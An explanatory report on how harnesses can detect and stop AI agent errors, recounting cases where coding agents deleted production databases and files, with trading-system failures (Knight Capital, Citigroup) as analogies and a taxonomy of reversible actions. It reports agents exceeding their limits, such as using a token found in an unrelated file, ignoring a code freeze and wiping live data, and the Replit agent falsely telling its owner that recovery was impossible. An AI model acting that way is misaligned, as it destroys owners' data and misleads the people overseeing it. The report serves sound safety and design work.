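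On HotpotQA's factual questions, every version of this lowered the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to between 35% and 39%. On ALFWorld's household tasks, the best version raised the success rate of an agent based on Qwen3-8B from 5.8% to 8.6%.

The break-even rule for reviewing answers explains how an accurate predictor of failure can do harm. For whole runs, intervention helps only if the share that would otherwise fail is above $d/(r+d)$, where $r$ is the share of failing runs it rescues and $d$ is the share of successful runs it ruins. In a pilot on ALFWorld, intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones, so it could help only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail, and about 89% did. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring both rates on about 50 tasks before using such a system. Wink may have done better partly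 because it told the agent what was wrong, while their system warned the agent only that it was likely to fail.

Duan and colleagues tried to predict whether an agent would recover from a particular error. Their method, ReCoF, combines classifiers trained on past recoveries with a language model's judgement of the current error. It uses up to five steps of the run, ending at the error. The table compares ReCoF's accuracy with that of the language model alone and that of always predicting recovery. The figures for always predicting recovery are calculated from the published results. The last column gives the share of unrecovered errors that ReCoF correctly identified. All figures are percentages.

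| Agent | Always predict recovery | Language model alone | ReCoF | Unrecovered errors identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 70.0 | 73.8 | 74.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 76.5 | 64.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 77.1 | 58.9 |

ReCoF is clearly better than guessing, but it misses between a quarter and two fifths of the errors that agents fail to fix. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is barely more accurate than the language model alone. Duan and colleagues also gave ReCoF the location of each error, which a real system would first have to find. They did not intervene in any runs, so they can't say whether help would have fixed the errors that ReCoF picked out.

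Finding the error may be the harder part. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of runs and judge whether each had passed the point of no recovery. Its positive judgments were correct 82% of the time, but it identified at most 28.8% of the runs that had passed that point and flagged fewer than 9% of failures in advance. Giving it the task's requirements as well as the task's name raised the share of runs it identified from 18.2% to 28.8%, so a monitor should at least have the original instructions.

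Even with a good prediction, the decision depends on what a wrong choice would cost. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent will recover alone, $L$ the loss from waiting if it doesn't, and $K$ the harm from interrupting it if it would have. If intervention reliably fixes the error, it is worthwhile when

$$q < \frac{L}{L+K}$$

When interrupting an agent that would have recovered does as much harm as waiting for one that won't, the harness should intervene if recovery is less likely than not. When waiting could do ten times as much harm as interrupting, the harness should intervene unless the chance of recovery is above 91%. None of these predictors has been shown to be reliable enough to support that much confidence.

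A harness should therefore check irreversible actions before they happen instead of predicting what the agent will do afterwards. If such actions are as rare as Anthropic's figures suggest, checking all of them may be practical. After a reversible error, a short wait is reasonable as long as the agent isn't creating more work to undo. Zhao and colleagues found that successful recoveries took a median of five steps and failed attempts took 12, so an agent still working on the same problem after several steps probably needs help or a fresh diagnosis.

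## Agents that destroyed data, and what was recovered

Irreversible actions are rare in recorded runs, but people are more likely to write about them. Since July 2025, owners have reported that agents deleted their databases, websites and file collections, often within seconds or minutes. In most of these cases, at least some of the data was recovered. In the two best-known cases, the data was recoverable all along, although the owner had good reason to think it was gone.

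Some of these accounts are more reliable than others. A case is called confirmed here if the company that ran the affected system agrees it happened, self-reported if only the user describes it, and disputed if the people involved disagree.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026). On 24 April 2026, the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. The agent found a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It looked for a token, a key that authorises requests to the hosting provider Railway, and found one in an unrelated file. It then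 deleted the production volume in nine seconds with a single request.

The volume also held its own backups, so they disappeared with it. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He alerted Railway's chief executive on social media within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored the old copy and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

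PocketOS was without its recent data for about three days before Railway recovered it, and both companies confirmed the recovery. Crane posted the news on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees and adds that the customer has "all their data". Earlier, Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* had reported a permanent loss of three months' data, and Techzine had also described recent data as not fully recoverable.

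Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters such as hardware failure, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. He doesn't say outright which copy Railway used.

When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it. Crane noticed the deletion soon enough for such a delay to have saved the data, but the agent had used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command, apparently without an agent. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and did not mention off-site copies. PocketOS was therefore lucky to get a recovery that Railway did not promise its customers. Railway has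 since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

### Replit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code for its users. Fortune (2025) reports that he had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

According to Lemkin's posts of 18 July, which LatestLY reprints, the agent then wrongly told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. He later found that "the rollback did work". Fortune also reports that he recovered the data, but says he did so manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said that the company had backups.

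Anyone could have checked the agent's claim against Replit's documentation, which already stated that a rollback reverses database changes, as The Stack points out. The agent may have lacked this information, since rollback is a feature of the platform around the model, but a model can give a confident answer without it. Even an honest error of this kind is dangerous, because an owner who believes it may give up while the data is still recoverable, or overwrite the surviving copy while rebuilding. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent. The PocketOS case suggests that owners should also question information from dashboards and support staff.

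### Five other losses

In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost DataTalks.Club, the course website he runs, while using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and destroys server setups from a written description. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, he forgot to supply the file that lists what already exists, so the agent created duplicates. He then supplied the file, expecting the agent to continue removing the duplicates, but it used Terraform to destroy everything on the list, including the database and the snapshots he had relied on as backups.

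In the July 2026 case, the agent confused a production database with a test one. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that can compare two versions of a database's structure. For the comparison, Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes first. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault") that the agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated plan that left out two of them. The command was called "diff", so even a person who approved every command might have taken it for a harmless comparison.

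In September 2026, another developer told Claude Code to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes how the agent began deleting an old test copy that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders. These pointed to the live files. The agent had written its script not to follow links, but Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that it checked only for symbolic links, a different kind of pointer. The script deleted the 7,332 files in the test copy and 48,218 live ones, about 540 files a second. It also destroyed the project's local version history. Claude Code has an undo feature, but Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* notes that it doesn't cover files deleted by shell commands.

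The case from October 2026 may not have involved an agent. Anonymous sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeats the claim but also reports a denial by the broadcaster, TV4. TV4 first blamed a technical fault. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own, and later that day TV4 attributed the loss to human error at Mastiff, "not AI", according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 has not published its investigation. Both sides accept that the edit is gone, and TV4 says the backup system failed.

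William Baude, a law professor, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message in which the agent admitted deleting his syllabus and a year of notes, and asked whether he could restore them from Dropbox. He could restore them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

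| Case | Time taken | Who raised the alarm | What came back | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | Unclear, but Crane knew within 10 minutes | The database, through Railway | Confirmed |
| Replit | Unclear | Unclear | The database, by rollback | Confirmed |
| DataTalks.Club | Unclear | Unclear | The database, in about a day, with help from Amazon's support staff | Self-reported |
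| Website with Prisma | About 10 minutes | The agent | Part of the data, from backups and other sources | Self-reported |
| 48,218 files | 103 seconds | The agent | No recovery reported | Self-reported, in a post since deleted |
| *The Challenge* | Unclear | Unclear | No edit, but the raw footage survived | Disputed |
| Lecture notes | Less than a lunch break | The agent | The files, from Dropbox | Self-reported |

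Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. In at least three of these cases, however, the agent stopped and reported the damage. Such a report lets the owner start recovering at once, but here it came after the deletion had finished. The owner could recover only what remained in surviving copies.

### Explanations after the fact

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. In a reply that he calls a confession, the agent said it had broken its rules by guessing instead of checking, running a destructive command that nobody requested, and not reading Railway's documentation. It explained that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) presents the reply as a detailed analysis free of hallucination.

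The agent's reply is weak evidence of why it deleted the data. The model generated the reply by continuing the text in its input, which by then included its rules, the record of the deletion and a question from the person it had harmed. Anyone with the same rules and record could have written most of the list without knowing why the agent acted. Only the assumption about staging is a claim about why it acted. Testing that claim would require the text the agent wrote before it sent the request, which Crane's post doesn't quote, and even that text might not reflect what led to the action.

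Replit's agent is an even less reliable source on its own behavior. Tom's Hardware reports that, when pushed, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". No log could confirm this, and the agent had already been wrong about whether a rollback would work, a claim Lemkin could check by trying one.

An agent's fluent explanation of an error also doesn't show that it could have caught the error beforehand. By the time it explains, it has been told that something went wrong, which works like an oracle label. A test of whether the PocketOS agent could have caught its error would have to restore its context to the moment before the request and ask it many times, without a hint, to check its plan. The test would also have to include harmless commands, to count false alarms.

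Such explanations can still help an investigator decide where to look. For example, the remark about staging is a reason to check whether the volume's identifier showed which environment it belonged to.

### Who was responsible

Many commentators blamed the users for careless permissions and missing backups. The Daily WTF criticised PocketOS for keeping a powerful token in its code, but it also criticised Railway's tokens. Grigorev largely blamed himself, saying in an account quoted in Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder's production database, Indian-origin peer slams 'childish' prompt* that he relied too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself. In the September case, an up-to-date copy on another machine would have saved the files.

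Crane puts most of the blame on the tools. He had created the token to manage web addresses, and says he was never warned that it could also delete databases. Railway asked for no confirmation and stored the backups in the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the company's setup process didn't make this option obvious. Prisma's makers also accept that their tool was part of the problem. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, announces a version with no reset command and no shadow database, and Prisma admits on its blog that such tools have historically done "almost nothing" to protect people from their own mistakes.

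The earlier deletion at Railway is the best evidence for Crane's side. A customer made the same kind of irreversible error through the same interface, apparently with no agent involved, so the danger did not come from agents alone. Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard, so it knew how to build the safeguard. Users still need their own copies of their data, because a provider can protect them only from errors it has foreseen, and only on its own systems.

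Written instructions did little to protect the data in any of these cases. Crane's project rules prohibited destructive commands, Lemkin had declared a freeze, and the September developer had told the agent to leave the originals alone. The September agent seems to have tried to comply, since its script checked for links, but a rule can't stop an agent from breaking it by mistake.

### Why the cases can't give a rate

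These reports show that agents can destroy live data within minutes, and some explain why the loss was or wasn't permanent. They can't show how often this happens. People rarely report runs in which an agent left the database alone, or cases in which the owner quickly restored a deleted folder, which makes agents look more dangerous than they are. Companies also have reasons to keep serious losses quiet, which makes agents look safer, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

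The cases can't be used to compare models either. Where reports identify the model, it is a version of Claude. Replit's agent, for example, used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude may appear so often only because many programmers use it. Agents built on other models have also destroyed data. The engineer Jack Vanlightly describes a case in which Google's Gemini CLI deleted a user's files.

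The sample probably also distorts how much data people recover. People usually post about a disaster within a day or two, before anyone knows what can be recovered, and later corrections may get less attention. PocketOS's data seemed permanently lost for most of a weekend. Hosting companies could produce much better figures. Railway, for instance, could now count how often customers cancel a deletion within the 48 hours, and how many of those deletions came through the API that agents use.

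## Knight Capital and the time available to stop a fast machine

The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. Trading firms have used fast machines for much longer than companies have run agents, and regulators have investigated some of their failures in detail. One of the best documented happened at Knight Capital, an American firm that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software, which didn't involve a language model, made millions of unintended trades in about 45 minutes, and the loss nearly bankrupted the firm. Staff knew within minutes that something was wrong, but they couldn't stop the trading and made the problem worse while trying to fix it.

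### How 212 orders led to four million trades

Most of the detail comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight sent orders to exchanges through a program called SMARS, which split each customer order into smaller ones. An old feature of SMARS, called Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders even when the customer's order was complete, but nobody noticed because it was not in use.

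In 2012, Knight wrote code for a new New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) trading programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A server with the new code would treat a flagged order as one for the NYSE programme, while a server with the old code would start Power Peg. Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. Installing in stages probably gave little protection, since the NYSE programme didn't start until 1 August.

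At 8:01 that morning, an internal system began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages.

When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and kept sending small orders without counting the shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded the customers' orders as complete, but that information never reached SMARS. From 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, which is nearly 19,000 trades per order and about 1,500 a second. The SEC's press release (2013) puts the number of orders at more than 4 million, whereas the settlement refers to "millions" of orders and 4 million completed trades.

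### What each minute cost

*Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports that Knight first put its loss at $440 million and later at $461.1 million. Either figure averages about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, though Knight didn't lose money at a steady rate.

The trading sped up. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) compared NYSE volume that morning with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12% higher in the first minute and 116% higher by the third. The difference peaked at 9:58, when volume was about six times the average. These figures cover all trading on the exchange, so they are only a rough guide to Knight's own activity.

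The loss also depended on the positions Knight was left with. It held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owed $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had sold without owning. Popper (2012) explains in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that the firm's buying had pushed up many prices, and that it appears to have lost most of the money when it sold the shares back at lower prices. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares Knight had accumulated at a discount.

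A larger position is usually harder to sell without moving the price. Suppose the position grows steadily and the loss on each share is proportional to the size of the position. The total loss after $t$ minutes then grows with the square of the time:

$$L(t) = L_{45}\left(\frac{t}{45}\right)^2$$

Under this assumption, Knight would have lost about $6 million if it had stopped after five minutes, compared with $51 million at a constant rate. It would have lost about $97 million in the last five minutes. Nobody knows the true curve, but if it was similar, a quick stop would have saved far more than the average loss rate implies.

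### Where the 45 minutes went

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | The warning emails begin |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and senior staff see large positions building up in one account |
| About 9:35 | NYSE officials call Knight |
| Unknown | Staff remove the new code from the seven working servers |
| 9:58 | NYSE volume peaks relative to its recent average |
| About 10:15 | The faulty trading is over |

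The time of the call comes from a press report, based on unnamed sources, that the technology site Slashdot quotes. The exchange's chief executive also said it contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. Detection therefore took about five minutes at most, which leaves about 40 for deciding what to do and stopping the orders. It is unclear how those 40 minutes were divided or who ended the trading. The SEC says Knight stopped sending orders, but according to the press report, the exchange called several times and then decided to shut the firm off.

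Staff had trouble finding the source of the trades because the positions were building up in an account that also held positions from other systems. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions but not their limits, so staff had to know the limits already. It gave no automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, which made some of its figures wrong. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading.

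### A rollback that spread the fault

During the search, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. According to the SEC, this made the problem worse. Those servers went back to the old code, which included Power Peg, while flagged orders were still arriving.

The SEC describes this step in only a few sentences, but they are consistent with the rest of its order. The eighth server had failed because it ran old code on flagged orders, and the rollback made the other seven do the same. If Knight divided orders evenly among its servers, about eight times as many new orders would then have triggered the fault. The SEC doesn't give the time of the rollback or say how many of the 212 customer orders it affected. A rollback shortly before 9:58 could explain the peak in trading, but there is no direct evidence for this.

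Knight restored its earlier code while orders still carried the flag, and that code had been safe only as long as no order did. Returning to the last version that worked is a standard response to a fault, and the new code was an obvious suspect on its first day of use.

Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the trades whatever their cause. The same rollback, based on the same wrong diagnosis, would then have wasted some time but caused no new trades. When a system is doing damage quickly, it is therefore usually safer to stop it before trying to repair it.

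### Safeguards that don't wait for a diagnosis

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, already required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have automatic controls that block orders before they go out. The controls must catch orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be wrong or duplicated.

Knight's unwanted positions built up in an account on which it had set a $2 million limit, but the limit could not block orders. The positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a limit that could block orders would have stopped the trading in about a second. Even at a hundredth of that rate, it would have stopped the trading within a minute and a half.

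The SEC also suggested a control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. A check has to come after the last program that can introduce an error, and Knight's 212 customer orders were valid when they passed the earlier checks, before SMARS created the bad ones. A finance professor disagrees with the SEC in jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, arguing that code which receives its input only from other code wouldn't normally repeat the checks. He compares repeating them to asking for a customer's password at every step. His stronger criticism concerns the missing test in 2005, which he considers the worst failure and which happened five years before the rule existed.

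A kill switch can help when no specific limit has caught the problem. Flanagan (2012), in *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*, reports that two US exchange operators, Direct Edge and Bats, introduced automatic and manual switches within four months of Knight's failure. Critics doubted that exchanges could tell a runaway program from a firm with many genuine orders, and feared that the automatic limits would be too high or too slow to help.

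IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* describes a different objection from Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, who said that a switch run by the exchange might stop all of a firm's trading when only one part had failed. The risk is real, but a firm can reduce it by having its own switches for separate systems. SMARS accounted for roughly 1% of US share trading and Knight as a whole for about 10%, so a switch for SMARS would have stopped only about a tenth of Knight's trading.

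Price limits offered less protection. A price band blocks trades outside a set range around a recent price, and a circuit breaker halts trading in a stock whose price has moved too far. In a statement quoted by the law firm CMS (2012), the SEC's chair said circuit breakers had halted some of the affected stocks and helped limit the damage. But the SEC linked Knight's trades to price moves of more than 5% in only 75 of the 154 stocks. A price limit can easily miss a program that trades far too much at ordinary prices. Knight's own limit on order prices was set at 9.5% from the best price in the market, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as all 212 of these orders did.

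### Five seconds in 2010

A pause can also help by giving other people and programs time to respond. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. One firm's program had sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

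The control, called stop logic, pauses trading when a chain of automatic sales would push the price outside a permitted range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't complete any trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). This gave buyers time to return. In testimony for CME, Duffy (2010) said that the price rose from 1056.75 to 1097 in the three minutes after the pause.

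The timing suggests that the pause helped, but one case can't show what would have happened without it. The pause also didn't stop the original program, which kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A five-second pause is more useful for a shortage of buyers, which can end on its own, than for a faulty program that keeps running. It would have done little about Knight, because SMARS would have kept sending orders afterwards.

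### Why most of the trades stood

Exchanges can cancel completed trades, but only under narrow rules. Nasdaq's rule, for example, covers trades at prices "substantially inconsistent with the market price at the time of execution", according to Treasury & Risk (2012). An unintended trade therefore still stands if its price was reasonable.

City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that the NYSE found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. One of the six was Wizzard Software, whose shares had risen from $3.50 to $14.76. The SEC's final count was 154 stocks, so the NYSE cancelled trades in about 4% of them.

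Such narrow rules make sense because the people who traded with Knight had done nothing wrong, and many had probably made other decisions based on those trades. Cancelling all the trades would have moved much of Knight's loss onto them. Knight instead had to offset its trades with new ones and bear the cost.

### Citigroup's error ten years later

A later error tested several of these safeguards. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for value. This created orders to sell $444 billion of shares.

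The trader did check the total. But a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, close enough to the number the trader expected. The software then gave 711 warnings in a single window that showed only 18 at a time. The trader dismissed every warning that traders could override. A second window gave the correct value of the remaining orders, $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

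| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| Created by mistake | $444 billion |
| Blocked by limits that traders couldn't override | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | $1.4 billion |

Automatic limits blocked or suspended more than 90% of the value. The pace of selling also limited the loss, because the trading program was spreading the sales over the rest of the day and most of the remaining shares were still unsold when the trader cancelled. Citigroup lost $48 million, less than Knight, but the two errors are too different to credit better safeguards alone for the smaller loss.

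The first orders went out at 8:56:40. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. Detection took about ten minutes, and finding the mistake and cancelling the orders took about three and a half, whereas at Knight detection was the shorter part. Citigroup's monitoring staff did not help. One team saw the market fall and searched the news for a cause, without realising that it was looking at its own firm's orders. Another team, whose system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking regulator.

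A limit on the total value of a group of orders would have stopped the whole error. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but the London desk had none. Another safeguard suspended orders in a stock once its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup raised that threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and then didn't review it for two years. Automatic limits work faster than people, but someone has to put them in the right places and keep them up to date.

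### What an enforcement order can't explain

John Allspaw, an engineer who works on large web systems, warns against treating the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, he argues that a regulator's task is to compare a firm's conduct with the rules. The order lists what people failed to do but doesn't explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. He also suspects that readers judge Knight's precautions by the size of the loss, and asks whether the precautions would seem as careless if the firm had lost only $1,000.

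Allspaw asks what made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code, whether staff had received similar emails before and trusted them, and what made the rollback look like a good idea. The order leaves these questions open. The 97 emails may have looked routine to people who received many such messages, even though they seem like a clear warning now.

The order also contains little about the pressures on Knight. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports that the SEC approved the new NYSE programme only about a month before it started, and that the exchange had already changed its rules 35 times that year. The exchange replied that it had published the details the previous October and that Knight had tested the system successfully. Knight's rivals didn't appear to have similar problems.

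Two readers disagreed with Allspaw's article. Richard Cook, a researcher on accidents, replied that no investigation can be fully objective, because people who know the outcome judge differently even when warned about this bias. The other, who signed as JC, argued that hindsight wasn't the issue, since the SEC had called years earlier for limits on orders before they reached the market. JC is right about the missing limits, which the rule already required. Allspaw's objection applies better to the technician, the emails and the rollback. The SEC's order is good evidence that a working limit could have stopped the trades, but poor evidence about how the staff reasoned.

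### What carries over to agents

Limits on the number or size of actions carry over well to agents if the harness enforces them. In the September 2026 case, an agent deleted 48,218 live files along with a test copy of 7,332 files. If the harness had counted the files in the test copy, without following its links, and allowed only that many deletions, at least 40,886 of the live files would have survived, even though nobody had foreseen the problem with the links. This check is much like comparing the orders that leave SMARS with those that enter it.

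Limits on speed help in fewer cases. They would have slowed the deletion of those files, but PocketOS lost its database through a single request. A trading firm can add up its exposure in dollars, but a deleted database, a message to the wrong person and a leaked password have no common unit, so a harness would need a separate limit for each kind of action. It might have to block the most damaging kinds unless a person approves them. Citigroup's 711 warnings show that the approval request also has to be short enough to read.

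A stop that needs no diagnosis may be even more useful for agents than for trading systems, because the cause of an agent's behaviour is often harder to find. Someone who sees an agent doing something strange should be able to cut off its access first and read the trace later. The switch must be outside the agent's control and work without its cooperation. For emails and payments, a harness could also copy the futures pause by letting the agent prepare or cancel them while the harness holds them back. This would work less well for tasks where each step depends on the previous result.

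Markets also have central venues that can cut off a firm or cancel a trade under rules their members know in advance. An agent may act through a dozen services, none of which has a record of everything it does. A company can send all of the agent's actions through one central gateway, but this works only if the agent has no other way to reach those services. The PocketOS agent found a key in an unrelated file and could have used it to bypass such a gateway.

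Stopping a system also doesn't reverse what it has already done. When SMARS stopped trading, Knight still had $6.65 billion of positions to unwind. An agent stopped halfway through a job may leave a database partly changed or some of a company's customers with the wrong bill. The repairs needed then depend on which of the agent's actions someone can still undo.

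## Which agent actions can be undone

An agent stopped halfway through a job may have read fifty files, renamed one, booked a hotel room and sent an email. Reading the files changed nothing, and anyone with access can restore the old file name. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and nobody can take back an email that the recipient has read. Researchers have classified actions by how far they can be undone, so that a harness can determine before each action whether the agent may take it on its own.

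### Classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world outside the agent. An idempotent action, such as reading a file, changes nothing. A reversible action $a$ has an exact inverse $a^{-1}$, so that doing one and then the other amounts to doing nothing:

$$a^{-1} \circ a = \text{id}$$

Creating a file is reversible because deleting it restores the earlier state. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can lead to an acceptable state, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee. An irreversible action, such as settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data, has no compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one.

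"Idempotent" is a confusing name for the first class. The word usually means that repeating an action has no further effect. Switching on a setting fits that definition, but it changes something the first time, and Zhai and colleagues count it as reversible.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes, numbered R0 to R4, and suggest a policy for each.

| What can happen afterwards | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Suggested policy |
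|---|---|---|---|
| There is nothing to undo | Idempotent | R0, no effect | Act alone |
| The earlier state can return exactly | Reversible | R1, restorable | Act, then notify |
| A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Compensable | R2, compensable | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | No separate class | R3, hard to recover | Ask every time |
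| Nothing can reverse or offset the effect | Irreversible | R4, irreversible | Never act without explicit permission |

Zhai and colleagues also classify actions in general, while Waghmare and Sufi classify each call according to its inputs and the caller's permissions. Waghmare and Sufi count a call as restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user already has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Renaming the chat account to "Alex Turner" has an obvious inverse, so it would be reversible in Zhai and colleagues' four-class scheme. In Waghmare and Sufi's five-class scheme, its class would depend on whether anyone had recorded the old name and whether the new one had misled anyone.

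Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio $\rho$, the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They claim that a run of $n$ steps will include, on average, at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions that are neither, which is true only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If three of an agent's twelve tools are neither idempotent nor reversible, the formula predicts at least 25 such actions in 100 steps, but the agent might read 99 files and send one email. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of recorded tool calls were irreversible, which suggests that tool use can be very uneven in practice.

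### Booking a trip as a saga

The idea of compensation comes from databases. A database normally groups related changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. It may keep other users away from the affected records until the transaction ends, so a transaction that lasts for hours can make them wait that long. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, with other users' work running in between. If the saga can't be completed, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for the ones that already succeeded.

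Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel room, then a rental car. Each booking $T_i$ has a compensating action $C_i$, here a cancellation. The flight and the hotel succeed, but the rental company has no cars left, so the system cancels the hotel and then the flight:

$$T_1,\; T_2,\; T_3 \text{ fails},\; C_2,\; C_1$$

Recovery works backwards because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If an agent books a flight and then a hotel room at a rate offered only to the airline's passengers, cancelling the flight first would leave a room booking that breaks the hotel's rules. The booking would stay that way if the hotel cancellation then failed.

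The car needs no cancellation if the booking really failed. But if the rental company didn't reply, the agent can't tell whether the car is booked, and has to find out before doing anything else. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas*, an engineering article that also uses a trip as its example, describes a related risk, that a user retries and books everything twice.

The order of the bookings affects what a failure costs. If the airline charges $60 to cancel and one car booking in ten fails, booking the flight first costs an average of $6 per trip in cancellation fees. Booking the flight last avoids the fee because no later step can fail, but the seats may sell out in the meantime. Zhai and colleagues recommend leaving irreversible steps until late in a task.

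### What compensation leaves behind

After both cancellations the traveller has no bookings, but the airline has kept $60 and the hotel may have turned another guest away. If a colleague saw the itinerary and booked a seat on the same flight, cancelling the traveller's seat doesn't cancel the colleague's. This can happen because sagas let other people see and act on each step before the series has finished. Hiding the steps until the end would bring back the delays that sagas are designed to avoid.

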